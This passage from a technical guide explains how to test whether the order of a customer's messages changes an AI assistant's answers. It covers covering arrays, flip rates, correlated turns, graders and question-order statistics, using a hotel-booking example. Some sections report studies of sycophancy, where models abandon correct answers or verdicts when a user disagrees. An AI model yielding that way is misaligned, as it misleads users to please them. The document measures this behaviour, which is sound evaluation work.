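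The statistician E. J. Williams devised a better arrangement for experiments in which one treatment may still have an effect when the next begins. For four inputs, a Williams design is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. It is still a Latin square, but each input also directly follows every other input exactly once. To construct it, a tester starts with ABDC and replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet (and D with A), then repeats the replacement on each new order until there are four. With an odd number of inputs, the usual construction needs twice as many orders as inputs.

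Williams designs suit experiments in which an effect fades after one step, as when a drug leaves a patient's body. A customer's first message normally stays in the history until the end, so the budget may affect the final answer just as much when two messages follow it as when none do. The effect may also depend on a combination of positions, for instance if the assistant forgets the budget only when the dates come before it and the destination comes after. The Williams design above leaves out eight of the 24 possible orders of three of the four inputs, including B, A, C.

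### Covering every order of three inputs

Software testers met the same problem with devices and developed the *sequence covering array*. This is a set of orders in which every choice of t inputs appears in every possible order at least once, with other inputs allowed in between. An order and its reverse are the case t = 2. For t = 3 and four inputs, Kuhn and colleagues give these six orders:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

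Each of the six orders contains four ordered triples. ADBC, for example, contains ADB, ADC, ABC and DBC. The six orders therefore contain 24 triples in total, and since there are 24 to cover, each appears exactly once. No smaller set could work, because any three inputs have six possible orders and one conversation can include only one of them.

The next table compares the designs for four inputs. "Before" counts the 12 ordered pairs in which one input comes anywhere before another, and "directly before" counts those with no other input in between.

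| Design | Conversations | Before (of 12) | Directly before (of 12) | Ordered triples (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Simple Latin square | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Williams design | 4 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Sequence covering array | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| All orders | 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The array isn't guaranteed to be balanced. B and C each come first in two orders, but A and D in only one each, so a comparison of opening messages would rest on unequal numbers of orders. Running all 24 orders adds no new triples, but it tests each triple with the fourth input in every possible position.

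The arrays become far more useful as the number of inputs grows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers ready-made arrays for up to 100 inputs on its page *Testing Event Sequences*. Its program generates many random orders, keeps the one that covers the most new triples, adds its reverse, and repeats until every triple is covered. Chee, Colbourn and colleagues (2013) collected smaller arrays, both their own and other researchers', in *Sequence Covering Arrays*. The columns for triples and sets of four show how many conversations are enough to put every such group of inputs in every order.

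| Inputs | All orders | Triples, NIST | Triples, smallest in Chee and colleagues | Sets of four, smallest in Chee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 12 | 8 | 44 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 9 | 55 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 12 | 92 |

For a chat test, being able to download the 14 conversations may matter more than needing only 9. The number of conversations stays small because it grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs.

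Reviews of software failures support using "before" rather than "directly before". NIST reports that failures generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, such as whether device B was already connected when someone connected device A. The same is plausible for an assistant that rereads its whole history at every turn, but those reviews did not cover assistants. Kuhn and colleagues also have some evidence that testing the order of pairs is not enough. Their array for the laptop system exposed several errors that the order of two steps could not explain, though this was one confidential system and they do not say how many such errors they found.

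Each test in a sequence covering array uses every input exactly once, so these arrays won't show what happens when a customer repeats her budget. They also don't vary what she says. Kuhn (2023) discusses tests that cover combinations of input values in different orders, which would suit a tester who wants to change both the amount of the budget and when she states it.

Constraints on the order make the arrays harder to use. If A must come before B, the reverse of a valid order is never valid, and half of the orders in a standard array may be unusable. In the laptop test, half of the 12 orders ran the scan before anyone had opened the application. The testers repaired some by swapping neighbouring steps and replaced each of the others with several valid versions. Chee and colleagues proved that under such constraints, even finding the fewest orders that cover all the permitted pairs is computationally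 hard in general. With four or five inputs, a tester can list the valid orders and choose from those.

### Why no set of conversations is a guarantee

Passing all these tests would still not prove that order never causes a fault. Computer scientists have studied this limit in a much simpler system, the *finite-state machine*, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another and produces an output. The tester sees only the inputs and outputs.

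Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that for any finite set of experiments on a sequential machine, another machine could produce the same outputs in all of them and still behave differently in a further experiment. For example, if the longest test conversation has ten turns, an assistant could count the turns and ignore the budget from the eleventh onwards. Limiting the length of conversations doesn't help, since an assistant with enough states could respect the budget in 23 of the 24 possible orders of four messages and ignore it in the remaining one.

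A guarantee is possible if the tester can assume a limit on the number of states. If the assistant and an ideal version of it each have at most m states, any difference in their behaviour will show up on some sequence of at most 2m − 1 inputs. To see why, we can pool the states of both machines, at most 2m in total, and group together those that no test up to a given length can tell apart. If allowing one more input doesn't split any group, longer tests won't either. The pool starts as one group and can't end up with more than 2m, so there can be at most 2m − 1 rounds of splitting.

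With k possible inputs at each turn and a limit of m states, a tester would have to run k²ᵐ⁻¹ sequences, including those that repeat an input. Four inputs and a limit of three states require 1,024 conversations. A limit of five states requires 262,144, and ten would take about 275 billion. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978) gives a method that needs fewer tests, because it uses the known design to reach each state and then check which state the machine is in. But each hidden state the tester allows for beyond the design still multiplies the number of tests by roughly k.

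An assistant built on a language model has far too many states for this to work, because its state includes its history. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a history of 1,000 tokens could take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Moore also assumed that the machines had no random element, as Phillips notes in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*. An assistant that samples its replies may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

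Testers therefore have to rely on a different assumption, for example that any fault caused by order depends on at most three inputs. Chee and colleagues state the guarantee of a sequence covering array in these terms, and a test report should do the same. After running the array, testers can easily test the assumption by trying some random orders from outside it. If the assistant fails much more often on those orders, the fault probably depends on more than three inputs or on something else the array didn't control, such as position.

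### A plan for four inputs, one of which comes first

Suppose the agency wants to test these four messages:

- P: "I need a hotel in Lisbon for my mother."
- A: "She can spend 600 euros in total."
- B: "She needs step-free access."
- C: "She arrives on 3 May and leaves on 10 May."

P must come first because the other messages use "she". Each conversation ends with the same question, "Which hotel should she book?", making five turns in total.

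Before running anything, the tester writes down the requirements that the recommended hotel must meet in every order. It must cost no more than 600 euros for the whole stay, have step-free access and be available on those dates. The assistant may recommend different hotels in different runs, as long as each meets all three requirements. The tester also freezes the catalogue, so that prices and vacancies stay the same, and makes sure it includes several suitable hotels and several that fail exactly one requirement. If the assistant then recommends an unsuitable hotel, the tester can see which fact it failed to use.

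With P fixed, the other three messages have six possible orders:

PABC, PACB, PBAC, PBCA, PCAB, PCBA

The tester should run all six orders of A, B and C. Covering every order takes at least six conversations, so a covering array would not reduce the number, and a Williams design for three inputs consists of the same six orders. Across them, A, B and C each appear twice in each free position and twice directly after each of the others. To see whether putting the budget before the access requirement matters, the tester compares PABC, PACB and PCAB with PBAC, PBCA and PCBA. To see whether the assistant favours the most recent fact, the tester groups the orders by their last message.

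The plan also needs a case in which order should matter, since an assistant that always recommended the same cheap, accessible hotel would pass every test so far. The tester removes A and adds two messages, "Her limit is 600 euros" and "Her limit is 800 euros", directly before the final question, which for this pair is "What is the most she can spend?" One conversation keeps this order and the other reverses it. The right answer is 800 euros in the first conversation and 600 euros in the second.

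That makes eight scripts, and the tester runs each one several times. If the agency later wants to test eight facts after the opening message, it can use one of the eight-order arrays that Chee and colleagues list and put P at the front of each order. Those eight orders, plus two scripts for the changing limit, would bring the plan to ten scripts.

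## Running the conversations and telling an order effect from chance

The plan for the travel agency has eight scripts, and the tester runs each one several times. The tester must also decide what stays the same between runs, who writes the assistant's earlier replies, and whether the customer's messages can react to them. These choices determine what the tester can conclude if the assistant behaves differently in two orders. The tester must then check whether the difference is larger than chance alone would produce.

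### A fresh conversation for every run

Each run needs a new conversation with nothing left over from the last one. If a tester sends the budget-first script and then the destination-first script in the same chat, the assistant already has every fact before the second script begins. Stored memories should be off or empty, and the tester has to undo anything the assistant changed with its tools. Otherwise, if the assistant booked the last cheap room in one run, that room would be missing from the catalogue in the next.

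Even if every run starts in a fresh conversation, the model itself may change between runs. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) warn in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* that companies can update a hosted model without changing its name. If all the budget-first runs take place on Monday and all the destination-first runs on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like an order effect. Running the scripts in a shuffled sequence avoids this.

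### Live replies or replies written in advance

With live replies, the assistant answers each message in turn, as it would for a real customer. The test then includes any effect that order has through the assistant's own replies, such as the list of expensive hotels it may give when "Lisbon" comes first. But even two runs of the same order soon contain different replies, which adds variation between runs and makes the cause of a difference harder to find.

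The tester can instead write the earlier replies in advance and insert the same ones in every run. Let a be a fixed reply to the budget message A, and b a fixed reply to the destination message B. Each reply moves with its message, so the test compares

P(y | S, A, a, B, b, C) with P(y | S, B, b, A, a, C)

Only the final answer y now varies between runs of the same order, and the two inputs contain the same text in a different arrangement. The replies have to make sense in both positions. "Thanks, I'll keep to 600 euros" works in either, but "That should be enough for Lisbon" doesn't make sense in the order where the customer hasn't mentioned Lisbon yet. This kind of test misses any order effect that depends on what the assistant would have written itself.

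Conversations in the benchmark *TurnWise* have up to eight user messages, each of which makes sense on its own. An early version of GPT-4 wrote the replies to all but the final message in advance. The model under test answers only that final message, which comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of single prompts. GPT-4.1 then judges whether this answer is better than the one GPT-4 gave to the same message in a fresh conversation.

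GPT-5 Chat won 88.5% of these comparisons when it also had no history, and 83.5% when it answered at the end of a conversation. The win rates of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 fell by only about a percentage point, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the history. Win rates declined as the conversations got longer. Extra training on multi-turn conversations raised the win rate of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, at every length and made the decline less steep.

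This decline is not an order effect, since the longer conversations also contained more text and the scored message always came last. All the results come from single runs, so a one-point gap could be chance. To check whether it mattered which model wrote the earlier replies, the designers replaced GPT-4's replies with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Scores changed by no more than 2 points, which is reassuring, but the six models tested were all versions of Olmo 3 7B.

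Inserted replies may matter more when they contain an opinion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, inserted a verdict on a moral question into the history as the model's own answer, added one line of disagreement from the user, and asked for the verdict again. Which of the model's own replies they inserted made almost no difference, as long as the reply gave the model's usual verdict. When they inserted a verdict the model had reached in only a minority of its attempts, nine of ten models readily returned to their usual one, with effects of 33 to 77 percentage points. If a tester inserts advice the assistant would rarely give, the assistant may therefore abandon it easily, whatever the order.

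### A fixed script or a simulated user

A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the user in a test conversation. The tester gives it the user's goal and facts, and it writes each message in response to the assistant's last reply. Unlike a fixed script, it can answer the assistant's questions. But the two orders no longer contain the same user messages, so a difference in results may come from the simulator's wording or from extra turns rather than the order.

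*TurnWise* avoids simulators because of their cost and the risk that simulated conversations drift off the subject. It also cites earlier research on the difficulty of getting simulators to keep track of a conversation and stick to the user's goal. Either problem could spoil an order test, for example if the simulator forgets the budget or gives it two turns early. The tester can tell the simulator to reveal one fact per message in a set order, then check the transcripts for when each fact arrived.

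It's safer to keep every conversation under the order the tester assigned to it, even if the simulator departed from that order, and to report how often it did. Discarding the conversations in which it departed can bias the result. Suppose the assistant often asks about dates when it learns the destination first, and the simulator answers early. The tester would then discard more destination-first conversations, and those that remained would be the ones in which the assistant hadn't asked.

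| Method | What the two orders share | What is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages, live replies | The customer's exact words | The customer ignores the assistant's questions |
| Fixed messages, replies written in advance | All the text before the final answer | The assistant didn't write its own earlier replies |
| Simulated user, live replies | The customer's goal and facts | The simulator may not behave like a customer |

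For the agency, fixed messages with live replies make the best main test. If an order effect appears, the tester can insert the same replies in both orders and see whether the effect remains. A smaller set of simulated conversations can then show whether it persists when the customer reacts.

### How many flips chance produces

A common way to summarise the results is the *flip rate*, the share of items whose answer differs between two runs or two orders. Suppose the tester records whether each recommended hotel meets all the customer's requirements. It does so with probability p₁ when the budget comes first and p₂ when the destination comes first. If the tester runs each order once, the results differ when one hotel is suitable and the other isn't, which has probability

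p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

This is the flip rate between orders. Two runs of the same order also differ sometimes, with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) for budget-first and 2p₂(1 − p₂) for destination-first. The mean of these two flip rates within orders is

p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

Subtracting it from the flip rate between orders leaves

p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)²

If the probabilities are 0.9 for budget-first and 0.6 for destination-first, the flip rate between orders is 42%. Within orders it is 18% for budget-first and 48% for destination-first, or 33% on average. An order effect of 30 percentage points thus raises the flip rate by only 9 points, and an effect of 10 points would raise it by just 1. A tester who reported only the 42% would mostly be reporting run-to-run variation.

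The added flips are so few that they are easy to miss. With 50 runs of each order, the 95% margin of error on p₁ − p₂ is about 16 points either way, and if the tester pairs off the same runs to count flips, the margin on the added flips is about the same. That is precise enough to detect a 30-point difference in success rates but not a 9-point increase in flips. When a tester can mark each answer right or wrong and has many runs of each script, it's better to compare the two success rates directly.

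Flip rates are more useful for a large set of items with only a few runs each. If putting the budget first raises the success rate by 30 points on half the items and lowers it by 30 on the other half, both orders have the same average success rate. The flip rate between orders is nevertheless 9 points above the rate within orders, because each item adds the square of its difference in success rate (0.3² = 0.09), which is positive whichever order does better. This comparison needs at least two runs of each order for every item.

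The same calculation works when there are more than two possible answers, such as when the assistant recommends one of ten hotels. If it recommends hotel k with probability pₖ in one order and qₖ in the other, the added flip rate is ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

### Flip rates in 18 models

Paruchuri and colleagues measured both kinds of flip in Facet-Probe, a test of 18 models that accept images and text. They put the same material into a single prompt in six orders and counted a flip if any of the six answers differed. Averaged over the models, 24% of items flipped when they reordered images, 26% for ranked documents, 36% for multiple-choice options and 41% for passages of evidence. The figure was 50% for a mixture of text and images, though another language model had to judge those answers.

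More capable models generally flipped less. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average flip rate, at 13.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 17%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, reached 62%.

These rates can't be compared with the 42% in the example, because six runs give more chances for a disagreement than two. An assistant that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whatever the order, has a flip rate of 18% over two runs. Over six runs, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶, or 47%. Any control for run-to-run variation therefore has to use the same number of runs as the test it is compared with.

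As a control, the researchers ran the original order six times on two Gemini models, at a temperature of 0. The table gives the results for two sets of medical questions, one with images and one with passages of evidence.

| Questions | Model | Flips, same order six times | Flips, six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% |
| Images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% |
| Passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% |
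| Passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% |

Reordering produced more flips than repetition in every row, so order affected these answers. But for Gemini 3 Flash, well over half of the flips could have come from run-to-run variation. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, repetition produced nearly as many flips as reordering. A measure based on how far accuracy varied between orders was more stable. For multiple-choice options, this measure fell from 17.3 points to 14.1 for Gemini 3 Flash when the temperature rose above 0, while the flips that reordering added beyond repetition fell from 4.9 points to 2.2.

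The control covers only the Gemini models, which is a weakness because OpenAI's and Anthropic's reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting and may vary more. In a separate check, Paruchuri and colleagues made three identical calls per item and got differing answers 6% of the time from Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% of the time from ChatGPT 5.5. Taking the majority answer of the three changed the flip rates between orders by at most 4 points, which suggests that noise doesn't explain most of the flips.

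The control also repeats only the original order, but other orders may be more or less stable. In the travel example, subtracting only the budget-first flip rate would give 24 points (42 − 18), while subtracting only the destination-first rate would give −6 (42 − 48). A tester should repeat every order and subtract the average flip rate.

Facet-Probe included a test closer to the travel example, which reordered the turns in a dialogue. The researchers moved it to an appendix because the results were hard to interpret. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, the models' accuracy was 0.007 even with the turns in their original order, so there were almost no right answers that reordering could make wrong. Counting any change in the text as a flip doesn't solve the problem, because long free-form replies will differ on nearly every run.

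On synthetic dialogues made from factual questions, where accuracy was 0.69 to 0.95, the two Gemini models flipped on 8.5% to 18.5% of items by exact match. When two language models judged whether the content of replies had changed, in samples that included MultiChallenge, the rates were 50% to 85%. The judges agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The evidence that order matters within a single prompt is therefore much stronger than Facet-Probe's evidence about the order of turns.

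### What a flip rate conceals

A flip rate also doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. In the travel example, the 42% flip rate is made up of the 36% of pairs in which only the budget-first hotel is suitable and the 6% in which only the destination-first one is. Reporting the two parts separately takes no extra work, and the difference between them, 30 points, is the order effect.

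Counting flips alone treats corrections and mistakes as the same behaviour. Huang and Zhang replayed an answer, added a line of disagreement from the user, and measured how often the model changed its answer, subtracting the flip rate of a control with that line deleted. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when the user disagreed, and it gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. These experiments did not compare orders, but flip rates have the same limitation in tests that do.

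Flip rates also depend on how evenly a model's answers to each item are split to begin with. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on 240 moral questions 21 times before applying any pressure. When the user mildly disagreed, the effect was about 40 points larger on questions where the model's verdicts were fairly evenly split than on those where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten closest questions and 25.5 points overall. A tester could make the same assistant look steady or erratic by choosing settled or borderline questions, so it helps to report the two kinds separately. The settled questions were so numerous that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the user's opinion moved most.

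An assistant with a low flip rate in one test may have a high one in a similar test. GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user merely questioned the answer. Across ten models, the rankings under these two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. The agency should therefore not assume that an assistant unaffected by where the budget appears will also be unaffected by where the dates appear.

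### Why 1,000 turns may be worth only 270

So far each conversation has supplied one result, its final answer. Scoring every turn gives testers more data, but the extra turns add less information than their number suggests. If the assistant wrongly assumes at the second turn that the budget includes flights, it may repeat the mistake in the next eight. Counting those nine wrong replies as independent failures would make the result look more certain than it is.

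Suppose each conversation has m turns, every turn's score has variance σ², and the scores of any two turns in the same conversation have correlation ρ. The sum of the scores in one conversation has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent turns would give mσ². The variance is therefore larger by the factor in square brackets, which statisticians call the design effect, and dividing the number of turns by it gives the equivalent number of independent turns. For 100 conversations of 10 turns with a correlation of 0.3, that is

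1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270

If the assistant got 80% of the turns right, the correct margin of error would be 4.8 percentage points, rather than the 2.5 given by the usual formula for independent turns. Doubling the length of the conversations would raise the equivalent number of independent turns only to about 300, while doubling their number would raise it to 540.

Schessl tested how often this error changes the conclusions of a study. He took 202 conversations between five German speakers and four assistants, with 11,639 pairs of user message and reply, and calculated 66 measures for each pair. He looked for associations between these measures and labels such as whether the assistant's reply was manipulative. When he treated the turns as independent, 81 associations were statistically significant. Only 47 remained after he corrected for dependence within conversations, a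 loss of 42%. He also surveyed about 30 recent papers that reported statistics on turns, and 26 did not make this correction.

Schessl required each association to pass two different corrections. This is a strict standard, and failing it doesn't prove that an association is absent, so the 42% is not an estimate of how many published findings are false. He also tested whether the results from 152 of the conversations held up in the other 50. Of the associations that had passed the corrections, 57% did, compared with 30% of those that had passed only the uncorrected test. The corrections were informative but far from decisive. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the study had only five users and one author chose the measures.

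Schessl used a different formula for the equivalent number of turns, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which comes from research on ocean temperatures. In the example it gives about 540 instead of 270. The formula assumes that the correlation fades with distance, so if adjacent turns have a correlation of 0.3, turns two apart have a correlation of 0.09. That suits a measure such as the tone of a reply, which may drift gradually. But a wrong assumption about the budget can affect every later turn equally as long as it stays in the history, and then 270 is closer to the truth.

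### Resampling whole conversations

A tester can use the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty directly from the data, instead of choosing between these formulas. For a test with 100 conversations, the steps are as follows.

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the turns of each conversation drawn, and recalculate the result.
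3. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing single turns instead would break up the conversations and again treat turns as independent when they are not. In an order test, the two orders of an item also belong together. If the tester has run each of 50 different customers' requests ten times in each order, the unit to draw is a request with all 20 of its conversations. Paruchuri and colleagues resampled by item this way, and their flip rates had margins of about 8 points with 150 items and 12 to 15 points with 50.

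Repeated runs cannot replace a variety of requests. If the agency runs its eight scripts 100 times each, it will know precisely how the assistant handles one customer looking for a hotel for her mother, but not how it handles anyone else.

### Testing many orders at once

The six orders in the agency's main test can be compared in 15 pairs. If order had no effect and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The tests aren't quite independent, because each order appears in five of them. The simplest protection against such false positives is to choose one main comparison before running anything, such as whether the budget comes before or after the access requirement.

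If several comparisons matter, the tester can use Holm's method to correct for their number. With three p-values, the smallest has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and the tester stops at the first one that fails. Values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 would all be significant on their own, but with Holm's method only 0.01 is, because 0.03 is above 0.05/2, or 0.025. Huang and Zhang used this method for their nine main tests. They note that it doesn't correct for choosing those nine after a first look at part of the data.

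### Graders that track the conversation

All these calculations depend on the answers being marked correctly. For the agency's final question, a short program can look up the recommended hotel in the catalogue and check its price, access and vacancies. Most conversations need a human or a language model as grader, and the grade can depend on how much of the conversation the grader sees. For example, a grader who sees only the reply "The Miramar is a lovely choice at 750 euros" can't tell that it is wrong if the customer set a limit of 600 euros earlier in the conversation.

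*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) compared six automatic graders with human ratings of whole conversations. In one, GPT-4o graded each reply after seeing only the message it answered, and in another it also saw the full history. A third, the paper's own program, uses a language model to turn each reply into short statements of fact, stores them, and checks new statements against old ones. If the assistant says that skipping breakfast slows the metabolism and later that it has no effect on metabolic rate, the program reports the two conflicting statements. The table gives these three graders' rank correlations with human ratings.

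| Grader | MT-Bench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single turns | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, full history | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Program that tracks statements | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The gain from showing GPT-4o the history is the more convincing result, because the grader was the same in both cases. The program's own developers measured its further gain, and they compared it with a model that is now old. In a second test, the program was much better than GPT-4o at finding contradictions, but Shil and Samui wrote the six test conversations to match the kinds of contradiction the program looks for. The program checks only whether the assistant is consistent, so an assistant that gives the same false price throughout would pass.

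When the user asks for a change, the program stops comparing new statements with the old ones that the change replaces. This is important for order tests because a grader looking for contradictions would otherwise penalise an assistant for correctly switching from a limit of 600 euros to one of 800.

A language model that grades the full conversation may also be sensitive to order itself. A tester can reduce this risk by instead giving it the final recommendation and a list of the customer's requirements, always in the same sequence. The grader still needs the full conversation to detect some faults, such as an assistant contradicting its earlier advice. For those, the tester should have people grade a sample from each order and check that the automatic grader agrees with them equally well in both.

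## Asking two questions in both orders

The smallest order test has two questions and two orders. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the tester doesn't need a grader and can list every possible result. Pollsters ran tests like this on people long before AI assistants existed.

*Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes a Gallup poll of 1,002 people on 6 and 7 September 1997. Gallup asked half of them whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then US president, was honest and trustworthy, and then asked the same question about his vice-president, Al Gore. It asked the other half about Gore first. The table shows how many people said "yes".

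| | When first | When second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore was 18 points ahead in answers to the first question, but only 3 points ahead in answers to the second. With about 500 people in each half, the 95% margin of error on each shift is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either shift.

### Two measures of the difference

A question's *marginal order effect* is the share of "yes" answers when it comes second minus the share when it comes first. The effect is +7 points for Clinton and −8 for Gore. Adding the two without their signs gives a summed order effect of 15 points.

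Another measure, the QQ statistic (for "quantum question"), compares how often the two answers disagree:

q = P(answers disagree, Clinton first) − P(answers disagree, Gore first)

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives these probabilities as 22.1% and 22.5%, so q is only −0.4 points. The *QQ equality* is the claim that q is zero. The psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer derived it from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum physics. In this model, answering one question changes the state of mind that a person brings to the next. They and other colleagues later found that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. This is impressive because the model has no free parameter to adjust to fit the data, as *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* points out. The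 Gallup poll alone would be weak evidence, since its margin of error on q is about 5 points.

A tester shouldn't use the QQ equality as a pass mark for an assistant. A good assistant doesn't have to satisfy it, and an assistant can satisfy it even when order strongly affects its answers.

### How copying an answer can leave QQ at zero

*Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* argues that ordinary probability theory allows no question-order effect. This holds if everyone has two fixed answers that the questions reveal. If the first answer can influence the second, ordinary probability easily produces order effects. Kang proves that one simple rule produces them while keeping q at exactly zero.

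Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let u be the probability of a "yes" for Clinton when he comes first, and v the same for Gore. When Clinton comes second, the probability of a "yes" for him is

r × v + (1 − r) × u

so his marginal order effect is r(v − u). Gore's is r(u − v), the same size in the opposite direction. The two answers can disagree only if the respondent doesn't copy, which makes the probability of disagreement

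(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)]

Swapping u and v leaves this formula unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders and q is zero.

With u = 0.50, v = 0.68 and r = 0.4, the rule predicts 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore when they come second, which is almost what Gallup found. But it also predicts that 30% of respondents would give different answers about the two men, and only about 22% did. A likely reason is that people who trusted Clinton also tended to trust Gore, whatever the order, and the rule ignores this. The rule also predicts larger shifts where the two first-position shares are further apart, but Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship across surveys (a correlation of 0.04).

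If respondents copy "yes" more often than "no", q moves away from zero and equals (r for "no" − r for "yes") × (u − v). With the same values of u and v, a respondent who copies "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 20% of the time produces a q of about 7 points. A tester could use q as a clue to why order matters, but several mechanisms can produce the same value.

### Kang's procedure, step by step

Gallup needed hundreds of people because each gave only one pair of answers. A tester who can see a language model's probabilities for the next token doesn't need to sample answers. Kang's procedure has five steps.

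1. Ask the first question, with a system prompt that tells the model to reply with only the letter A or B. Each user message begins with a key, such as "A = Yes" and "B = No". Read the probabilities of the two letters and rescale them to add up to 1.
2. Make two copies of the conversation. Insert "A" as the model's reply in one and "B" in the other.
3. Ask the second question in both copies and read the probabilities again.
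4. Repeat the first three steps with the questions in the opposite order.
5. Repeat everything with the letters swapped, so that A means "No" and B means "Yes". Convert the letters back into answers and average the two sets of results.

This takes twelve readings for each pair of questions. The two orders and two ways of assigning the letters give four combinations, and each combination needs three readings, one for the first question and two for the second.

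Suppose the travel agency asks a model whether the Hotel Aurora is suitable for young children, and then about the Hotel Miramar. The probability of "yes" for the Aurora is 0.70. For the Miramar it is 0.80 after a "yes" for the Aurora and 0.40 after a "no". In the other order, the probability of "yes" for the Miramar is 0.50, and for the Aurora it is 0.90 after a "yes" for the Miramar and 0.60 after a "no". The probability of each pair of answers is the probability of the first answer multiplied by the probability of the second given the first.

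| Answers | Aurora first | Miramar first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 |
| Yes to the Aurora only | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Yes to the Miramar only | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| No to both | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 |

The Aurora gets a "yes" 70% of the time when it comes first and 75% when it comes second. The Miramar gets one 50% of the time when it comes first and 68% when it comes second. The marginal order effects are therefore +5 and +18 points, which add up to 23. The answers disagree 26% of the time in one order and 35% in the other, so q is −9 points.

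The tester has to measure the second answer after inserting each possible first answer. Multiplying the probabilities of "yes" from two separate conversations would treat the answers as independent and so miss the influence that the test is meant to find. Inserting the first answer also shows what happens after a reply the model would rarely give. Multiplying each result by the probability of the first answer keeps these rare cases from counting too much.

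The fifth step is there because a model may favour a particular letter or position in a list. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale changed the average answers of a model with about 3.5 billion parameters by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and Zhang found that such effects were mostly small in the models they studied, but GPT-5 mini leaned towards the last option by up to 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions, and towards the first by up to 15.8 points when they asked it to restate its verdict. Kang's swap changes both the letters and the order of the options in the key, so it can't show which change affected the model.

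### Near-certain answers and the effect of labels

Kang tried the procedure on one open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion parameters. Of the 18 pairs of questions, ten came from old surveys, five were new, and three were survey questions with the names changed in case the model had memorised the originals. One of those three pairs asked about the honesty of the British politicians Tony Blair and Gordon Brown.

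In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model's answers were nearly certain. Kang calls a pair *saturated* if more than half of its readings give one answer a probability above 99%. In a further test on eight pairs, Kang told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey, but seven were still saturated.

Kang's main conclusion was that saturated probabilities are a poor substitute for the spread of opinion in a survey. But order still affected the answers. The summed order effect was above 30 points in 14 of the 18 pairs, compared with 15 points in the Gallup poll. In one pair, the model always gave the same answer to both questions, whichever came first. Both answers were always "no" in one order, but both were "yes" 39% of the time in the other. Because the two answers never differed, q was zero even though the share of "yes" answers to each question moved by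 39 points.

Averaging over the two sets of labels hides how much the choice of labels mattered. The table shows five of the 13 pairs for which Kang swapped the letters. All figures are in percentage points, and the largest possible summed effect is 200.

| Pair of questions | Summed effect | Summed effect, letters swapped | q | q, letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty of two US politicians, 1997 | 56 | 92 | −56 | +92 |
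| Honesty of Blair and Brown | 156 | 5 | +36 | 0 |
| A pair with "approve" and "disapprove" | 62 | 0 | −62 | 0 |
| The pair with matching answers | 136 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Affirmative action for racial minorities and for women | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

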